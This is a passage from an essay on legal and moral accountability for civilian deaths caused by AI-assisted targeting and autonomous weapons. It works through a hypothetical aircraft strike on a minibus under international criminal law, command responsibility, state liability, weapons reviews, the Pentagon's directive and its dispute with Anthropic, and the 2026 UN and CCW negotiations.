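The slower review takes 161 more hours and prevents 60 more wrongful strikes, which is about two hours and forty minutes of an officer's time for each strike prevented. Twenty-one reviewers working eight-hour shifts could finish the slower review in a day. If a commander says the army had no time for a proper review, the problem may be that the army assigned too few reviewers.

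The reviewer is answerable for each of the 70 mistakes she approved, so she should be able to say what she saw and why she thought it was enough. Whether she is to blame depends on what a competent person could have noticed in 20 seconds. She is to blame for a man's death if the first line of his file said that he was a nurse and she missed it because she was looking at her phone, but she isn't to blame for missing a mistake that would have taken five minutes to find.

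The reviewer's excuse is that nobody could have seen the mistake in the time available. Thompson rejected a different excuse, that someone else would have approved the strike anyway.

Whoever set the pace has no such excuse. He knew, or should have known, that about 100 of the recommendations were wrong and that a 20-second check would miss most of them. He couldn't have said which civilians the reviewer would approve as targets, but he accepted that there would be about 70. Another competent officer would have made about as many mistakes, but giving her ten minutes for each recommendation would have prevented 60 of the 70.

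If she has to finish in 5.6 hours, spending ten minutes on one man uses up the time for thirty. So even if he answers that she was free to look longer at any case that worried her, she can't make up for the pace by being diligent. She would have to refuse the quota, and whether she can do that depends on him.

A better defence is that delay gets people killed. If the people on the list are about to attack a town, an army may be justified in accepting more mistakes to stop them. Anyone who makes this defence has to show that it is true of these targets and that more reviewers weren't available. That would be hard to show for men the army plans to bomb at home in bed, as Abraham's officers described, because they aren't attacking anyone at that moment and the bomb may kill their families too.

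The pace is therefore the larger fault, but the reviewer is still partly to blame. After a few hours she may well realise that she can't do the checks she is signing for. By continuing to sign, she tells everyone who relies on the review that someone has checked these targets. If she knows that one in ten is wrong and that she is catching fewer than a third of the mistakes, she knows roughly how many wrong targets she is approving. She should ask for more time and refuse to sign if she doesn't get it, unless the penalty for refusing is so severe that nobody could fairly expect it of her. Blaming her doesn't reduce the blame that the man who set the pace deserves, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them.

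The public may well blame only her. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term that *Crisis Governance at the Joints* applies to drone operators. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, the operator nearest to a machine protects designers, managers and commanders by absorbing the blame for failures they helped to produce. In the Zurich experiment on delegation, the victims mostly punished whoever made the final choice, which suggests that this could easily happen.

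An approval step can make this worse. Sparrow expected the speed of combat to push humans out of such decisions, but an army also has a reason to keep a human reviewer, since everyone else can blame her for signing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* cites the worry that requiring a human in the loop encourages rubber-stamping and shifts responsibility from institutions to the people on the front line. It suggests recording the reasons a person had at the time as well as the outcome. For these 70 deaths, a useful record would include what was on the reviewer's screen, how long she had, whether she asked for more time, and who refused it.

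## How can law and institutions make someone answer?

A record of who rushed the reviewer matters only if it reaches somebody who can act on it, such as a court, a senior officer or a parliamentary inquiry. Each can hold only some of the people behind a killing to account.

Suppose a major sends an autonomous aircraft over forty kilometres of road for six hours to attack mobile rocket launchers. It destroys a minibus with luggage on its roof and kills nine civilians. Three months earlier, testers had driven loaded minibuses past its sensors 200 times, and it had classified them as launchers 6 times. A defence ministry official filed the testers' report without sending it to the brigade. When the major asked whether the aircraft was safe to use around civilian traffic, he told her it was.

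About 40 loaded minibuses use that road in six hours. With an error rate of 3 per cent, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70 per cent. The attack broke the rule of precaution because the army had the test results and could easily have acted on them, but that alone doesn't mean anyone committed a crime.

### Prosecuting the person who sent it

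A prosecutor would probably start with the major. Under the Rome Statute, a war crime normally requires intent and knowledge. The major would be guilty only if she meant to kill civilians or knew that they would die in the ordinary course of events, which judges at the International Criminal Court have taken to mean virtual certainty. She thought the aircraft would attack rocket launchers, so she is not guilty.

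If she had read the test report and sent the aircraft anyway, she would have been reckless, meaning that she knowingly took a serious risk without a good enough reason. But a 70 per cent chance is far from virtual certainty, so the court might acquit her. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that an attacker who acts recklessly can be guilty of wilfully attacking civilians. Whether the major is guilty of a war crime could therefore depend on which court tries her.

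The official is harder to prosecute. He knew about the errors but attacked nobody. He can't be an accomplice to the major's crime if she didn't commit one. The Rome Statute does cover someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one, so he would be guilty if he had hidden the report because he wanted civilians to die. If he was lazy, or wanted to keep the programme on schedule, international law provides little basis for prosecuting him.

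National law can do more. Many countries punish manslaughter by gross negligence, and military codes punish soldiers who neglect their duties. But an army usually has to investigate and prosecute its own people. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building that the Taliban had occupied. Military investigators found violations of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people but prosecuted none.

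Human beings made every decision in that attack. Many unlawful killings already go unpunished because the law requires intent. Autonomous weapons are likely to add to their number, since the people who use such weapons will often have intended to attack something else.

### Command responsibility

A prosecutor might next try to charge the major's general. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander guilty of crimes that subordinates commit if the commander failed to control them properly. The commander need not have ordered or wanted the crimes, or even known about them, if they should have known. This rule looks promising for a case in which a machine attacked a minibus without anyone telling it to.

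The table compares the aircraft with a human pilot who murders the passengers after telling the general that he wants to kill civilians.

| What the prosecutor must prove | Human pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The general was a military commander, or effectively acted as one | Yes | Yes |
| Forces under his effective control committed a crime | Yes, the pilot committed murder | No, because the aircraft can't commit a crime and the major didn't |
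| He knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to | Yes, the pilot told him | At most, he should have known about the errors |
| He failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for prosecution | Yes, he could have grounded the pilot | He could have grounded the aircraft, but there is nobody to refer for prosecution |
| The crime resulted from his failure to exercise control properly | Yes, if grounding the pilot would have prevented it | There is no crime for his failure to have caused |

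The case fails on the second row because the court can try only human beings, and a war crime requires a guilty state of mind, which the aircraft doesn't have. Article 28 holds a superior responsible for somebody else's crime, so he isn't liable under it without that crime. Calling the aircraft a "subordinate" wouldn't help, because a subordinate who makes an innocent mistake doesn't commit a crime either.

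A court could extend the rule and treat an autonomous aircraft's attack as a crime because it would have been one if a pilot had done it deliberately. But the pilot's intention is most of what makes his act murder. Oddly, the extension could also make a general a war criminal for negligently letting his troops use a faulty autonomous aircraft, but not for negligently letting them use faulty artillery, even if the same number of people died. It would be more honest for legislators to create an offence, covering both cases, of recklessly using or supplying a dangerous weapon.

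Article 28 still applies when a human subordinate uses a machine to commit a crime. If the major had deliberately sent the aircraft to attack civilians, and the general had known and done nothing, the general could be guilty. Even then, convicting him might be difficult. In 2016 the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, of crimes his militia had committed in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him by three to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to control troops in another country.

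### Making the state pay

A state can't be imprisoned, but it can owe reparation for breaching international law. It is responsible if conduct attributable to it violates one of its international obligations. The aircraft's owners can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the aircraft is not a member of the armed forces, because the major is a member and the official also acts for the state. The prosecutor's problem of proving who knew what doesn't arise either, because the army as a whole had the test results, even though they were in the wrong office.

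The families still need somewhere to bring their claim. Their own government might take up their case, but the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. If the families sue in their own courts, the other state can usually plead immunity. In 2012 the International Court held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes, even though Germany did not deny the crimes.

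The state also owes nothing if it did nothing unlawful. If the tests had been thorough and the aircraft had attacked the minibus because of a fault nobody could reasonably have found, there might be no breach, even though the same nine people would be dead. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" for cases like this. A tort is a wrong for which the law makes somebody pay compensation, and in some areas the victim doesn't have to prove fault. A company that uses dynamite, for example, may have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows however careful it was.

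In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, Crootof argued that states should be liable for the serious violations of humanitarian law their weapons cause, even when nobody acted wilfully. In 2022 she extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians. A victim's family would only have to prove that the attack killed their relative. Crootof intended this liability to supplement criminal law, so a government couldn't spare an officer a murder trial by paying compensation.

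States have accepted liability without fault to one another before. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is absolutely liable for damage the object does on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed under the convention and the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. But falling satellites rarely harm anyone, whereas an army at war might face thousands of claims from people it regards as the enemy. It probably wouldn't pay them until the war was over.

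War torts could also make armies more careful, depending on how much they have to pay. Suppose a fleet of these aircraft wrongly kills four people in every 1,000 missions, and a better sensor would save two of them at a cost of $500 a mission, or $500,000 in total. After the Kunduz attack, the United States offered about $6,000 for each person killed. At that rate the sensor would save the army only $12,000 in compensation, so an army that thought only about money wouldn't buy it. At $300,000 for each death, the sensor would save $600,000, which is more than it costs.

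A government might prefer to pay quickly and close the case, and the families would then never hear about the official who misled the major. A compensation scheme would do more to make someone answer if the state had to publish what went wrong when it paid.

### Limits before the attack

Since courts would have trouble convicting anyone for the minibus, much depends on what the army does before it sends the aircraft. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. To review this aircraft, they would need its test results and the army's plans for where to fly it. A software update can change what the aircraft attacks, so one review is not enough.

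A review also needs to produce instructions that the user will see. "Do not use near loaded minibuses" would have been more useful to the major than a certificate of legality. She could have asked for a patrol only between two and four in the morning. If only two loaded minibuses use the road in those hours, that patrol has about a 6 per cent chance of attacking one of them, compared with 70 per cent for the six-hour patrol. She might also have limited the aircraft to a stretch of road that civilians had left, or to launchers that had just fired.

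These limits reduce the danger and give somebody a decision to defend. If an order reads "from 02:00 to 04:00, between these two bridges, only vehicles that have launched a rocket", an investigator can ask the officer who signed it why she chose those limits. The investigator would have very little to ask about an order to patrol the area as necessary.

Filler thinks commanders should have to earn the authority to use such systems, and that a commander who can't explain when and why a system is reliable shouldn't be allowed to delegate lethal action to it. He also thinks armies should deploy a system only if they can show in advance who answers for what. Developers would answer for design limits they could have foreseen, operators for how they use the system in context, commanders for authorising it, and states for the laws and institutions around it.

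The official who misled the major doesn't fit neatly into this division, because he didn't design, operate or command the aircraft. An army that adopted the scheme would also need to name someone to pass on test results, who could be dismissed for failing to do so. Otherwise the official could say, perhaps correctly, that passing them on was somebody else's job.

### Logs and inquiries

After the attack, investigators could read the aircraft's log. It might show that at 14:06 the software classified the minibus as a rocket launcher with 91 per cent confidence, and that it released a missile eleven seconds later. Filler calls this *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output. He distinguishes it from *accountability*, which requires a human who must answer for what happened.

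Filler thinks machines have an advantage here, because soldiers under stress often can't say accurately why they fired, while a machine can keep a detailed record of the information it used and the options it rejected. He wants logs that nobody can alter. But the log of this attack wouldn't include the filed report or the official's assurance to the major. The most important evidence is in the ministry's correspondence, so an army that records only what its machines do will document only the least blameworthy part of what happened.

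Accountability also requires someone who wants to find out what happened. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Full video of the strike existed from the beginning, but officials at first defended the strike, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". Reporters then showed that the driver of the targeted car worked for an American aid organisation and had been carrying water containers. The military admitted its mistake, but an internal review found no violation of the law, and nobody was punished.

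Dismissal is easier to justify than prison when nobody meant any harm. Filler's example is a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when a negligent collision occurs. The navy may still relieve her of command, because she was responsible for having a crew that could sail safely without her. An army could likewise dismiss the general if his staff sent out aircraft without asking for the test results, and nobody would have to claim that he was a murderer.

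A public inquiry can question people more senior than those a court-martial can try, such as the officials who bought the aircraft and the ministers who wanted it quickly. It can also make people explain a decision that was lawful, or even right. Walzer complained that no authority punishes leaders with dirty hands. An inquiry wouldn't punish them either, but it could make them say in public what they did and to whom. However, witnesses speak more freely if nobody can use their evidence to prosecute them, so a government may have to choose between learning what happened and convicting someone for it.

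### The American directive and the dispute with Anthropic

The best-known national rules on autonomous weapons are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each target. A commander can exercise her judgement by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what.

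The directive includes several measures that would have helped the major. It requires realistic testing, further tests after software changes, and training for operators. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions before continuing. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this in an urgent case, but the waiver can at least be traced to a named official. The weakness is the word "appropriate", because the department that wants to use a weapon also decides how much judgement is appropriate.

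Suppliers can set conditions too. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic, an AI company whose models the Pentagon was already using, refused to remove its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them.

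The Pentagon's spokesman said the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. He objected to letting a company dictate how the armed forces made operational decisions. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued in March.

Better reliability would answer Amodei's objection, so his statement doesn't commit him to the human-decision claim. The dispute was about who should judge when a weapon is reliable enough. The Pentagon has a strong argument that a government should make that judgment, because voters can remove a government but not a company. But "any lawful use" is a weak safeguard against errors the user hasn't been told about. The major thought her patrol was lawful. A supplier that knows how its product fails may be the only party able to warn her, and it should have a duty to do so whether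 or not it can veto the patrol.

### What the expert group agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This is close to the no-transfer claim, but it does not specify which humans are accountable, so a state could sincerely accept it and still find that the major, the official and the general all had an excuse.

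In early September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts finished three years of work on "a set of elements of an instrument". The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the foreign minister of the Netherlands, which chaired the talks, announced a consensus among 128 states. The text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that can't comply.

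The draft also defines a lethal autonomous weapon. According to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, the definition covers any combination of weapons and other components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair said the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it.

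In his example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but under the new one almost anything that can feed information into an attack might be, and so might need a legal review under Article 36. This could improve accountability, since faults can come from a distant sensor or database as easily as from the aircraft. But in a network, the sensor that finds the target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next. Reviewers can't examine every combination in advance, so an army would have to decide which ones to forbid.

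The group also removed material to reach consensus. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. The final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law.

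In the minibus case, the removal of design and development from the text probably matters most, because the fault showed up in testing and the official hid it long before the major gave an order. With traceability also removed, an army could still keep logs, but the elements wouldn't require a reluctant one to do so.

The ICRC (2026) had urged states to keep the definition and the prohibitions in the July draft and to add two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and the other would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature". A rocket launcher is military by nature, while a house becomes a military target only if soldiers use it. These rules would have prevented many mistakes, but they would have allowed the major's patrol, because she was looking for rocket launchers, and she would still have needed to know about the minibuses.

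### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee has dealt with autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In October 2026 it voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations. The committee's vote a year earlier was 156 in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly, which normally votes in December, adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). These resolutions aren't binding, but they show how few governments openly oppose negotiations.

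Governments that support new rules have different reasons. Egypt told the committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, which is the human-decision claim or close to it, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots warned mainly of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and the "erosion of accountability". A government could share those concerns and still accept that a machine may sometimes choose a target.

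Russia said it objected partly because of where the talks would happen. The United Nations reported that in 2023 Russia told the committee the resolution would undermine the expert group in Geneva, which it called the only ideal forum. Russia voted against the next year's resolution too, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the document's goal unacceptable. One good reason to keep the talks in Geneva is that the countries that make these weapons take part there. But every party there has a veto, which suits a government that doesn't want binding rules.

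Russia and the United States have both argued that existing humanitarian law is adequate. The United States has added that autonomy could protect civilians by making attacks more accurate, and that a ban might prevent this. The attack on the minibus did violate existing law, so new rules that only repeated that armies must not attack civilians would add nothing.

The better argument for new rules is that the existing ones are too general to show who failed. "Take feasible precautions" applies to everyone who plans an attack, and the official can say that he didn't plan one. A rule that someone must report known errors to every unit using the weapon would be much harder for him to evade. It also wouldn't stop anyone from building a more accurate weapon, so it should be acceptable to a government whose main concern is accuracy.

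### The Geneva conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for the review they hold every five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on one.

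Support had been growing quickly. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them members of the convention. By early September the figure was 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, a majority. During the conference, the coalition said that more than 95 countries had spoken in favour of a treaty.

The convention works by consensus, so a majority is not enough. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and Russia's objections to the procedure caused several formal meetings to be cancelled. The delegates never carried out the scheduled review of the convention. They reached a compromise after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

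The expert group now has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. The campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

People disagreed about how bad this was. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story.

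Nakamitsu is right that the mandate is an advance, since the group can now write an instrument and previously could only list elements of one. But the states that opposed binding rules in November will have the same veto in 2028, and the mandate gives them no reason to change their minds.

Even a binding protocol might not help with the major's case. One of the convention's existing protocols requires members to punish people who break its rules on mines and *wilfully* kill or seriously injure civilians. A protocol on autonomous weapons that copied this wording would not cover the major or the official. To cover the official, it would have to include recklessness and apply to people who test and supply the weapons as well as those who launch them.

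Governments that want stricter rules could negotiate elsewhere. Anews mentions the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots had suggested if the Geneva talks failed. In 1997, after earlier talks under the convention had produced only partial limits on anti-personnel mines, a group of governments negotiated a complete ban outside it. The United States and Russia have never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

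A state can act without waiting for any of them. Its parliament could make it a crime to send out such a weapon recklessly or to conceal its known faults, require a published inquiry whenever one kills a civilian, and set up a fund for the victims' families. If the minister's country had done this, the official would have had a good reason to forward the test report.
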